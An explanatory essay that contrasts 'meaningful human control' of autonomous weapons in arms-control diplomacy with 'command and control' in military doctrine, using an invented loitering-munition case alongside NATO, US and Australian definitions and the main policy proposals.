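# Two meanings of "control": meaningful human control of weapons and military command and control

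## Where the two uses of "control" come from

Meaningful human control is a requirement that campaigners, lawyers and diplomats have proposed for weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Its central idea is that people must keep substantial control over the use of force, but states have not agreed on a definition after more than a decade of talks. Armed forces used the word "control" long before, in the phrase "command and control", which means a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. Here, control usually means something narrower than command. Depending on the doctrine, it may be a partial authority, the regulation of forces, or feedback on how units are carrying out their orders.

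An invented case involves both uses of "control". A naval commander wants the mobile missile launchers on a stretch of enemy coast put out of action before a convoy passes. She issues a task order, which states what she wants done and its priority, timing, place and accepted risk. Her order is to destroy the launchers between two and five in the morning, attack nothing in the fishing town at the northern end, and lose no more than two aircraft. Software compares the order with the units that are free that night and proposes three courses of action, or plans for which units do what. She picks one that sends two surveillance drones, a boat that jams radar, and a loitering munition, which is a small flying bomb that circles an area until its sensors detect something matching a stored target description. An operator launches the munition at 2.40. At 3.20 it detects a launcher that no person has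 looked at beforehand, and dives into it.

A staff officer would probably say that the commander commanded and the software controlled. She decided the task, its limits and the risk. The software matched units to the task, kept them out of each other's way and reported on progress. He would consider this an ordinary night. A diplomat from a state that wants strict limits on autonomous weapons would focus on what happened at 3.20. No person chose that launcher or checked what stood next to it, so in her view human control over the attack was missing, or at best thin. The two would agree on every line of the log, and both use the word "control" correctly, but the staff officer is describing how a force was run over several hours, while the diplomat is judging one use of force within that period.

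Planners have already tested forces of this kind in war games. An article in War on the Rocks describes two that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American research institute, led with a hypothetical US task force in East Africa. The force had many uncrewed platforms and used "human command-machine control". People defined objectives and risk, and an AI-supported controller turned these into options for execution. The scheme is part of a concept that Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) set out for the US military in *Mosaic Warfare*. Supporters count machine control among the concept's strengths. The Hudson Institute, for instance, expects it to complicate an opponent's decisions. A diplomat who didn't know this background would think "machine control" meant what she had come to the talks to prevent.

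### Commander, staff, operator and weapon

A commander has the lawful authority to make decisions and give orders, and is accountable for the results. Her staff officers collect intelligence, prepare plans and write out her orders, but she makes the decisions. The operator activates or supervises a weapon. All of them belong to a chain of command, which the US Army lawyer Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, traces from the front-line commander up to the commander-in-chief.

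As Miller describes, commanders normally work through rules of engagement, limits on area and time, and lists of places that nobody may attack, rather than deciding each shot. They can also reserve the riskier decisions for a higher rank. The order in the coastal case uses some of these tools.

The planning software has taken over work that staff officers used to do. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, observes in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that such systems could replace the human planning staff entirely. He asks whether meaningful human control would forbid them or only require safeguards, such as a way to switch them off. Of the machines in this case, only the one in the air over the coast is an autonomous weapon system.

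Much of the literature starts from the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The full text, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, also covers weapons whose operator can override them but need not approve each target. Miller cites the Patriot air-defence system as a near equivalent because, in automatic mode, it selects and engages targets unless its operator aborts the launch. A cruise missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen falls outside the definition, and the Department classes it as semi-autonomous. The wording dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the new version and found that the Department had dropped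 "human" before "operator" while defining an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it first appears.

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, points out that this definition rests on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. In the coastal case, the planning software may well be the most sophisticated machine, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because it picks units and leaves the choice of targets to others. The loitering munition may be quite simple and still qualify. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists a real example, the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area and attacks without a person approving the specific target.

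No definition of autonomous weapons has international agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses one close to the American definition. Some opponents of these weapons have instead described them as machines that act on their own deliberations, beyond the instructions of their makers and users. Miller reasonably objects that this description settles the argument in advance, since nobody could control such a machine. The American definition specifies that no operator needs to step in after activation, but leaves open whether the limits people set beforehand amount to control.

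### The forum and the phrase

States have debated that question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the convention dates from 1980, has 128 states parties and works by consensus. A single objection can therefore block a new measure. Its members first held a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014 and later gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2026 they gave that group two years to develop an instrument but left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

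Delegations that decide by consensus tend to choose phrases they can all accept, even if they understand them differently. Miller grants that this ambiguity helps diplomacy but thinks it has little value once somebody has to apply the term as a legal obligation. UNIDIR was less concerned in 2014, noting that the law of war already contains concepts such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

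The phrase "meaningful human control" is slightly older than the meetings. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining it. Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new ones. On 23 April 2013 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It published *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, the same day, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The term "human control" was already in use. Experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had warned of the loss of human control, and the US directive of 2012 also used the term.

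Article 36 added the word "meaningful" while disputing a piece of British military doctrine. In 2011 the defence ministry issued a doctrine note on unmanned systems. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 replied that the doctrine called this promise into question, and that the government had to spell out what kind of control it meant.

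Article 36 also wrote that somebody will always set certain parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". Setting such parameters is a large part of what commanders do, and most of what the commander in the coastal case did. The group wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks, for which it listed requirements of information, human action and accountability. One attack may include several target objects. But if a weapon carries out several attacks, each of which calls for a timely look at the target and its surroundings, human control is no longer meaningful.

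The paper uses "meaningful human control" in two ways. Article 36 proposes a duty under international law for states to keep each attack under meaningful human control. It also uses the phrase as a test for banning weapons, and asks the British government not to develop systems that "could undertake attacks without meaningful human control". Zamani, in his Lieber Institute article, finds the shift confusing. The two uses are connected, because the group wanted the ban to cover fully autonomous systems that are incompatible with the duty. But an attack can meet the duty even if the weapon fails the test. The duty concerns what people do in a given attack, while the test, taken literally, concerns what a machine is able to do in any attack. If the operator had watched through the munition's camera and confirmed the launcher before the dive, the attack would have met the duty on most accounts.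 The munition would still fail the test because it could attack with nobody watching, and so would a Patriot battery with an automatic mode. The group did not take its argument that far. It acknowledged that ships already carry automatic anti-missile systems, and that people defend their use as lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, according to UNIDIR. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for delegates to the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014, and at the May meeting many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion. As the phrase spread, people stopped adding "over individual attacks", so it could equally refer to control over a weapon system as a whole, or over its critical functions of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. UNIDIR also saw a difficulty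 for armed forces, because they use "control" to cover a whole series of processes, from collecting intelligence to deciding to attack. It asked whether the requirement applied equally at every stage.

People disagree about who must exercise control over a weapon, and when, for that control to be meaningful. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that asks its operators for permission to strike a vehicle fifteen seconds before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question, because a campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas and its designers had shaped its behaviour long before that.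 In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) finds that some parties to the debate think control requires a hand directly on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who coded part of the targeting software years earlier.

Article 36 returned to the problem in a briefing for CCW delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016). The briefing gives a central role to the commander, who weighs what she expects a weapon to do, in a time and place she understands, against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Military planners distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the war as a whole. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level, over each attack, and do not accept orders from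 the higher levels as a substitute.

### Two readings of the diplomatic term

Writers on military uses of AI have since interpreted "meaningful human control" in opposite ways. In one interpretation, it is close to command. Miller defines it as the control necessary for responsible command, because commanders answer for whole operations and do not directly control each engagement. Under his definition, a commander using the loitering munition must be able to understand what it can do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected.

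Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the opposite reading in *Meaningful Human Command*. They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them, and they associate it with micro-management. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", under which a commander states her intent and its limits and the machine decides how to act within them.

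## What control means in military doctrine

Both readings depend on a contrast between control and command. Armed forces draw that contrast in different ways, but they largely agree on what command is. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) and the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) both define it as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. This authority belongs to one person, never to a headquarters. A commander can delegate decisions but still answers to her superiors for what her subordinates do with them.

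Australian military doctrine treats accountability as a separate element of command, and covers it in more detail since an inquiry into Afghanistan found a gap. A commander is accountable for what happens under her command regardless of her "personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The doctrine's example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, the force lost an aircraft and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command accepted responsibility for the raid in public testimony.

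The phrase "command and control" has been less stable. The U.S. Army now defines it as a properly designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over their forces. In 2012, Army doctrine replaced the phrase with "mission command", which then had to name a staff function, a system and a philosophy of leaving the method to subordinates. This confused people, and the Army restored the older phrase in 2019. Colonel Rich Creed, who ran the Army's doctrine office, explained in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that his staff had listened to soldiers and recognised that command and control was still fundamental. NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE) reported in *Mapping of C2* (2020) that the alliance's only commonly agreed definition of the phrase was in a glossary for communication and information systems, and that nobody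 had carried it over into doctrine, a gap the centre called "remarkable".

"Control" on its own varies most, even between services of the same country.

### A share of authority

NATO's glossary has long defined control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under that commander. NATO needs a term for authority narrower than command because the member states that supply forces for its operations keep full command of their own troops and delegate only part of that authority to the alliance.

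A commander with operational command can deploy units, assign or reassign missions and forces, and delegate operational or tactical control to subordinates (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2024). Only operational command allows the commander to regroup the force to suit the mission. Operational control is narrower. Sõnaveeb's *operational control*, an entry from an Estonian term database, defines it as authority to direct assigned forces on specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or location. Whoever holds it can deploy the units and keep or assign tactical control over them, but cannot employ their components separately. Tactical control covers only the detailed and usually local direction of movements that a task requires.

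In the coastal case, suppose the two surveillance drones belong to an air force detachment that also flies two radio-relay aircraft. If the naval commander receives operational control of the detachment for one night, she can send it to watch the coast and let a ship's captain direct its movements, but she cannot split off the relay aircraft for a separate job further south. The air force remains responsible for the crews' postings and spare parts. These fall under administrative control, which Sõnaveeb describes as authority over personnel management, supply, services and other matters outside the operational mission.

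A headquarters can coordinate forces it does not command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) covers "supported" and "supporting" relationships as well as the authorities of a NATO commander. In such a relationship, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, a senior commander names the headquarters best suited to plan, coordinate and synchronise certain activities, and sets priorities for the others.

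This kind of control depends on delegation rather than on the holder's ability to exercise it. If the naval commander's radios fail, she can't direct the detachment, but she still has operational control of it until someone takes it back.

Australian doctrine now combines this approach with another. The Australian Defence Force's 2024 edition keeps a table of operational command authorities in an annex, but its chapter on the theory of control divides the subject into direction, feedback, information and communication. These are also the U.S. Army's four elements of control, and they mainly describe work that commanders and staffs do rather than a permission they hold.

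### The regulation of forces

In US joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, to control is to "manage and direct forces and functions" within the commander's authority (quoted in McGiffin, 2024, *Mission (Command) Complete*). Control helps commanders and staffs work out what they need, allocate means and bring separate efforts together. The US Army similarly defines control as the regulation of forces and of functions such as intelligence, supply and firepower to accomplish the mission as the commander intends.

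The Army considers command more of an art and control more of a science, because much of control concerns measurable things, such as how fast units move, how much fuel they burn and how long they need to start and finish a task. The science of control also includes rules of engagement and other legal limits. Control becomes more complex at each higher level, whereas command stays much the same. Commanders talk to each other through command channels, while headquarters use separate staff channels to exchange planning information, status reports and controlling instructions. The staff officer who said that the software "controlled" the coastal operation was thinking of this kind of work.

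How much control a force needs depends on the situation, and the Army illustrates this with the German attack on France in May 1940. The German army, famous for leaving decisions to junior commanders, relied on detailed march tables to move its tanks to France on a few roads through the Ardennes forest. Some commanders felt that their assigned routes restricted them too much and failed to keep their columns in order. On the second morning, General von Kleist blamed the disorder on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if it got worse. A few days later, at the river Meuse, the German army expected those leaders to act on their own initiative. The French had chosen tight control by senior officers throughout, which suited a carefully planned battle but failed when events moved too fast for the plan.

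Other military writers use "control" to mean the power to decide, and ask which level of command should hold it. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, describe a continuum along which commanders pull control up or push it down. Strategic risk, complex problems and a small number of operations favour pulling it up, while poor communications and the need for speed and adaptation favour pushing it down. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx would have fallen apart if groups within it had made their own decisions. They also predict that automating tactical units will drive "meaningful control up in echelons", because a tactical officer could not process information fast enough to intervene usefully in a group of machines. If they are right, human control is most likely to disappear from the tactical level, where Roff and Moyes insist on it.

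U.S. joint and Army doctrine both describe control as "inherent in command". This is consistent with NATO's practice of delegating control separately if command of a unit always includes control of it, but someone can have control without command. American forces also delegate operational and tactical control, and the U.S. military's dictionary has long included a definition close to NATO's, in which control is authority that may be less than full command.

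### Feedback to the commander

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (MCDP 6, 1996), which the Corps' online library still marks as current, proposes that command is the exercise of authority and control is feedback about its effects. In the traditional view, both run from the top of an organisation to the bottom, and commanders impose control on the people under them. In the Marines' model, information about the unfolding situation flows back to the commander, who changes her orders in response. The whole system, commander included, comes under control when it responds to what is happening, so seniors do not "have" control of juniors.

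The U.S. Army also includes feedback, as one of its four elements of control, and says it should flow down from higher headquarters as well as up. So the two services recognise much the same process but disagree about which part of it to call "control".

One cycle of that process might run as follows in the coastal case. Suppose intelligence officers have counted six launchers. The commander's task order sets the goal, which is that none of them should work by five in the morning. Control measures then set limits. These are directives that assign responsibilities and coordinate movement and fire, and here they include a boundary around the fishing town, a time window and separate flight paths for the drones and the munition. After the munition dives at 3.20, a drone reports one launcher burning. The staff, or software working for them, compares this report with the goal. The comparison is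 a subtraction:

*error = desired state − observed state*

The desired number of working launchers is zero and the observed number is five, so the error is −5, or five launchers too many. The commander sends another munition, and later reports reduce the observed number to two and the error to −2. With half an hour left, she can accept more risk to her aircraft and keep trying, or she can change the desired state, for instance by sending the convoy on a route that only four of the original launchers could have reached. Either decision starts a new cycle.

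The Army makes the same comparison by asking how the actual situation compares with the desired end state and whether the plan needs adjusting to bring the two together.

Control measures differ from the goal because they limit how the commander can pursue it. She wants to reduce the number of launchers to zero, and the town boundary rules out some ways of doing so, but she isn't trying to "reduce the error" on the boundary itself. *The Failed Thermostat* (2018), a Strategy Bridge commentary on command and control, blurs this distinction by counting prohibitions, such as the law against shooting prisoners of war, as negative or dampening feedback. A prohibition that applies before anything has happened is better described as a limit, because feedback begins when somebody reports a breach and a commander responds.

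The subtraction also uses the observed state, which may differ from the actual one. If the drone mistakes a burning decoy for a launcher, the staff will believe that four launchers are left when there are five. They will calculate an error of −4 instead of −5 and stop one launcher too early. The U.S. Marine Corps opens its manual with a fictional battle in which a display shows enemy helicopters flying along a single route for six hours. An intelligence sergeant has found that they are power lines swaying in the wind. His general could have moved forces to meet an attack that did not exist, even though the whole reporting system was working.

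Accurate reports are not enough either. In the same story, a lieutenant called Connors sees that the hill she has orders to attack is empty. She reports this and asks her company to cancel the planned shelling, but she knows that a change would upset the battalion's timetable. Her report contains the difference between the plan and the situation that feedback is supposed to reveal, but it becomes control only if somebody with the authority to change the order does so in time.

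The munition's dive lasts seconds, and the drone's report reaches the commander after the explosion, so she can use this feedback to change the next attack but not this one. The Marines acknowledge such limits. They consider it a delusion to think that commanders can be "in control" of a battle with any certainty or precision, and they compare good command to a basketball team cooperating rather than a player moving chess pieces. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* concludes that centralised control leaves the thinking to one person, while decentralised control requires it at all levels.

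### Control over a weapon

The U.S. Marine Corps accepts that a gunner may be in control of a weapon and a pilot in control of an aircraft. It also mentions the "fire control" of a weapons system and the command and control of a guided missile in flight, which happens so quickly that only computers can do it. It then sets these technical forms aside to discuss the overall conduct of military action.

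The general definitions might suggest that military "control" always means coordinating forces and never permission to fire. Fire control does not disprove this. In an Abrams tank, as McGiffin describes it, a gunner and targeting computers analyse the threat, but the vehicle commander decides whether to engage. Here "control" refers to the technical work of aiming, not the decision to fire.

US joint doctrine for close air support, which covers air strikes near friendly troops, defines terminal attack control as the authority to direct the manoeuvres of attacking aircraft and clear them to release weapons. A specially qualified controller, usually on the ground with the troops, exercises this authority through one of three numbered types of control. Air defence units follow a separate set of rules, called the weapons control status, which a commander declares for a particular area and time.

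| Rule | What somebody must know before firing | Who approves what |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal attack control, type 1 | The controller sees both the target and the attacking aircraft | The controller clears each attack |
| Terminal attack control, type 2 | The controller cannot see the aircraft at weapon release, or cannot see the target, and may use current information from a scout, drone or other source | The controller clears each attack |
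| Terminal attack control, type 3 | The controller knows the target and sets restrictions, such as an area, a time or a type of target, but need not see the target or the aircraft | The controller gives one clearance for several attacks in the same engagement |
| Weapons free | The firing unit has not positively identified the target as friendly | The air defence commander gives permission in advance |
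| Weapons tight | The firing unit has identified the target as hostile under the rules of engagement | The air defence commander gives permission in advance |
| Weapons hold | The firing unit is defending itself or has received a formal order | A superior must order any shot that is not in self-defence |

Terminal attack control is about permission to use force, so armed forces do not use "control" only for coordination. In types 1 and 2 a person approves every attack, which is close to the human control over "individual attacks" that Article 36 demanded. Type 1 goes further than many diplomatic proposals, because the controller must personally see the target and the aircraft.

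Type 3 looks more like the order in the coastal case. The controller sets limits in advance, and several attacks can follow from one clearance. But when a crewed aircraft attacks under type 3, the pilot still finds each target and decides to release each weapon, while the controller listens to the engagement and can call it off. Type 3 is therefore not a precedent for letting the munition choose, because taking the pilot away would remove a judgement that the procedure relies on.

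These rules also have a narrower purpose than the diplomatic requirement. Close air support means attacking near one's own troops, and the control is so detailed mainly to avoid hitting them. A strike far behind enemy lines normally needs no terminal attack controller, even if more civilians are near the target. The rules would not require one for the launchers on the coast.

The controller has control without command. He may be a sergeant, and the pilot may be a major from another service. He has no general authority over the pilot, who still commands the aircraft, but for a few minutes he has authority over one part of what the pilot does. NATO calls this kind of partial authority control. The commander of the ground troops remains responsible for the weapons used to support them.

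Two weapons control statuses, weapons free and weapons tight, let a unit fire without approval for each shot. They differ mainly in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Under weapons free the unit may fire at them, while under weapons tight it may do so only in self-defense. Both statuses specify what the unit must establish about a target, but neither by itself requires a person to identify it, so a battery could meet the weapons tight standard through its software's classification.

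In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and that the battery's crew had fired in self-defence. No weapons control status would have prevented this, since even weapons hold allows self-defence. People had set the rules and fired the missile, but they acted on a machine's mistaken identification. A diplomat might well ask whether their control was meaningful. For the air defence commander, the weapons control status had served its purpose of setting when the crew could fire.

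Nuclear forces use "control" for two aims that can conflict. Negative control means preventing any launch or detonation that the proper authority has not ordered. Positive control means ensuring that the weapons work when that authority orders their use. Locks that open only with a code strengthen negative control, but they can weaken positive control if the code fails to arrive during an attack. "Positive control" had a different meaning during the Cold War, when it was the name of a procedure in which US bombers flew towards their targets and turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. In current terms, that procedure mainly provided negative control, because the bombers would not attack without a further order.

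In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A missile crew must check that the order is genuine, and at least two people must act together to carry it out. These rules control permission to fire more tightly than terminal attack control does, but they require much less knowledge of the target. The crew need not know which target the missile is set to hit or who is near it. The planners who chose the target and the president who gives the order must make any judgement about either.

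## What meaningful human control asks of people, part by part

Governments have begun to break the diplomatic requirement down into things that people must know or be able to do. One list appears in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), where Secretary-General António Guterres summarised the views that governments had sent him. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, put the number of contributing states at 73, alongside 33 civil society organisations. On this list, people must retain:

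- enough information, including about the weapon's capabilities and the context of its use, to ensure that they comply with international law;
- the ability to exercise their judgement as far as international humanitarian law, the law of war, requires;
- the ability to limit the types of tasks and targets;
- the ability to limit how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates;
- the ability to change its objectives or missions;
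- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it.

States have not agreed on this list. Guterres compiled it from separate submissions, without prejudice to any state's position, and at least one state told him that a focus on meaningful human control was not useful. Several states added that nominal human input, which makes no material difference to how the machine selects or engages targets, is not enough.

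An invented munition helps show what each item requires people to do. On another night, the naval commander from the coastal case wants to silence the air-defence radars behind the coast while her drones cross it. She has a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals and carries one warhead. Her staff limit it to two types of military radar, an area of 20 by 20 kilometres and 40 minutes in the air, after which it destroys itself. An operator can reach it by radio as long as the enemy doesn't jam the link.

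### Information and judgement

Before the launch, the commander who decides on the attack must know how the munition behaves and what is in the box. This includes how often the munition's seeker mistakes one radar for another and what it does when a radar switches off. It also includes where the radars are, who lives near them and whether a civilian airport uses similar equipment. Relying on the manufacturer's brochure and last month's map would not meet this requirement.

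The standard requires enough information for a lawful attack, but not complete information. The box covers 400 square kilometres. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and films a strip two kilometres wide needs two hours to cover it, three times the munition's 40-minute flight time, so the commander can't have a current picture of the whole box. She may not need one if the only radars in it stand in open country and stay there, but many radars sit on trucks. If a crew needs ten minutes to pack up and ten to set up again, it can drive for the remaining 20 minutes of the flight and cover about 13 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour. A radar that stood in a field at launch could be transmitting beside a school when the munition finds it.

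Lena Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, objects that the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information of this kind, so a separate requirement adds nothing. Her objection is a good reason not to call the requirement a new rule, but people still have to gather the information. The U.S. Army lists information as one of its four elements of control, and an intelligence officer's report on the box would fall under that element. None of the doctrinal senses of control covers knowledge of how the machine will behave, which comes from tests and training long before the operation.

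Judgement concerns what people do with the information. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions to reduce that harm. The commander has to weigh these things before the launch, and again if she learns something relevant while she can still act on it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) discusses a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. This would clearly fail as meaningful control because the person fires every shot without judging whether to fire.

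In his Lieber Institute article, Masoud Zamani finds the wording about judgement unclear. "The extent required by international humanitarian law" could refer only to existing rules, or also to new ones for autonomous weapons. He also finds it unclear whether the machine may make some of these decisions itself.

Command is the nearest doctrinal term for this item, because the commander decides and answers for the result. But command is an authority that she holds whether or not she uses her judgement. If she approves the attack without reading the order, she has commanded and remains accountable, but nobody has exercised the judgement included in the list.

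### Limits on targets, place and time

Somebody must decide before launch what types of target the munition may attack and make sure it keeps to that limit. In the example, a staff officer loads the signal patterns of two military radars. A pattern broad enough to match any strong transmitter would fail this requirement, and so would software that added new types of target during the flight. Some of these limits may have been set years before the operation. *Regulating human control* describes how lawyers who review a new weapon can approve it with conditions, which then become part of the rules of engagement and users' training.

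In doctrine, assigning a task belongs to command, while a limit on targets is a rule of engagement or another control measure. These closely match the requirements of meaningful human control, but the limits in doctrine are usually meant for people, who use their own judgement when applying them. A gunner with orders to fire on radar trucks would hold his fire if he saw children climbing on one. The munition only measures the radar signal, so the same limit prevents less harm when a machine applies it.

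The limits on duration, area and scale are the 40 minutes, the box and the single warhead. These best fit the doctrinal term "control measure", since commanders have long drawn boundaries and set time windows. Their purpose in the diplomatic list is to keep the commander's information true until the explosion. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) explains that control over a projectile depends on how long after the human decision it takes effect, and on what could change in between. Roff and Moyes similarly expect commanders to be less able to predict outcomes as the area grows, the time lengthens and the surroundings become more complex.

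The radar trucks show how much the time limit matters. A crew could move 13 kilometres in 40 minutes. Israel's Harpy NG can search for up to nine hours, and a crew with the same truck could spend more than eight and a half of those hours driving. If nobody updated the information during such a flight, the time limit would be only a formality.

Staff officers and diplomats also judge the same box by different tests. For a staff officer, the box has worked if the munition stayed clear of the drones' flight paths and attacked in the right sector. For a diplomat, it must also be small enough for somebody to understand what an attack inside it would do. A box that is adequate for keeping aircraft apart can be much too large for anyone to understand the effects of an attack.

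### Power to change the mission or stop it

After launch, somebody must be able to give the machine a new objective in time for it to matter. Suppose a drone spots a column of refugees entering the north of the box. The commander cuts five kilometres off the northern edge, and the operator sends the munition its new boundary. Under doctrine, the commander's decision would count as command, since a commander can reassign missions.

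However, doctrine defines command as an authority, whereas the states' list requires an ability. If the enemy jams the link, the commander still has command, because she is entitled to change the mission and the operator has a duty to carry out her order. But this part of meaningful human control has failed, because the munition goes on searching the old box. Zamani criticises the list for mixing such technical functions with legal standards. He also thinks it neglects the differences between munitions, which nobody can call back once they are active, and larger systems such as planning software.

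The power to interrupt or deactivate the weapon is closest to supervision. An operator has to watch the flight, recognise that something is wrong and have time to stop it, much as a Patriot operator can abort a launch. One operator could not do this with a broken link or with forty munitions to watch. Zamani mentions the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria. Even when the equipment works, an operator may fail to intervene, because people tend to trust a machine's decisions too much, especially when their only job is to override them.

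The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts, went further in 2014 and demanded a means of quickly suspending or aborting every attack. Horowitz and Scharre reject this, arguing that nobody can recall a rock after throwing it, so such a rule would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. Their argument works against a rule for all weapons, but it is less convincing for the munition, because a rock has a target when it is thrown, while the munition may search for half an hour before it has one. Being unable to stop a weapon matters more the longer it searches.

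### One flight in both vocabularies

The table follows the munition's flight and labels each human act, first as part of meaningful human control and then in military terms. It covers the case where the link works.

| Time | What people do | As meaningful human control | In military terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Testers measure the seeker's errors and instructors teach the operator its limits | Information about the weapon | No close term among the senses of control |
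| 1.10 | An intelligence officer reports two radars in the box and a civilian airport just outside it | Information about the context | Information, an element of control |
| 1.25 | The commander weighs the risk to people near the radars and orders the attack | Judgement | Command |
| 1.30 | A staff officer enters the two radar types | Limit on targets | Control measure |
| 1.32 | The same officer enters the box and the 40 minutes | Limit on duration and area | Control measure |
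| 1.40 | The operator launches the munition and starts to watch its flight | Power to interrupt, from launch onwards | Execution of an order, then supervision |
| 1.55 | The commander shortens the box and the operator sends the change | Power to change the mission | Command, then direction through the control system |
| 2.12 | Nobody acts; the munition finds a third radar, which nobody had located, and dives into it | None | None |
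| 2.25 | Staff study a drone's pictures and compare the result with the goal | None of the six items | Feedback |

The states' list omits the launch, although it is the most visible thing anyone does, and it also omits assessment after the attack. At 2.12 there is no human act for either vocabulary to describe, and the argument is about whether the earlier acts make up for this.

Suppose the enemy jams the link at two o'clock. The operator can no longer change the mission or stop it, but the jamming doesn't undo anything people did before the launch. Guterres described the six items as "necessary elements". Read literally, this would mean that the munition leaves meaningful human control as soon as the jamming starts, and that a missile nobody can recall or redirect is never under such control. Few armed forces would accept that. The main proposals avoid the problem by giving some items more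 weight than others.

### How the main proposals weight the parts

Article 36 put most weight on information. Its 2013 paper, as Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, requires the operator and those who plan the attack to know about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must then start the attack with a positive action, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. None of these three requirements includes a power to abort, so jamming alone would not violate them. The third radar is a bigger problem because nobody knew it existed, and so nobody could have known why it was a suitable target, beyond its signal matching a pattern.

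Horowitz and Scharre also emphasise informed decisions, but they set the standard by looking at how people already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that people activate and supervise without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre consider the human control in these cases meaningful, and regard any definition that would forbid them as impractical. They arrive at three components:

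- the operators make conscious, informed decisions;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

The munition could meet this standard even with a jammed link if the commander knew enough about the box. The states instead list testing and training as measures that help to achieve human control, not as part of it. The weakness of starting from current practice is that common practice may not be good enough. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether control should apply to the rules of engagement, the individual attack or the design of the weapon.

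Roff and Moyes first ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, then for accurate information, timely human action, the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. Their standard for intervention is looser than the states' list, since "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another machine may intervene. They are strict about the number of attacks. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, after a legal judgement about the new attack. A munition with one warhead can't break this rule, but a drone that carried six missiles and flew from radar to radar could. They admit that the law has not settled how far apart the targets of a single attack may be. Striking six radars spread over 400 square kilometres might count as one attack or as six, and the drone's legality on their account would depend on the answer.

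In *Autonomous weapons*, a submission to the Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a new legally binding instrument. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people, a position S. Kate Devitt (2023) notes in her chapter *Meaningful human command*. It also wants to ban those that are unpredictable by design. Other autonomous weapons would face constraints, including human supervision and the ability to intervene. This position gives most weight to limits on targets and to interruption. The munition targets radars, so the ban on attacking people would not cover it, even though a crew may be in the truck. It would have trouble meeting the requirement for supervision and intervention once the operator lost the link.

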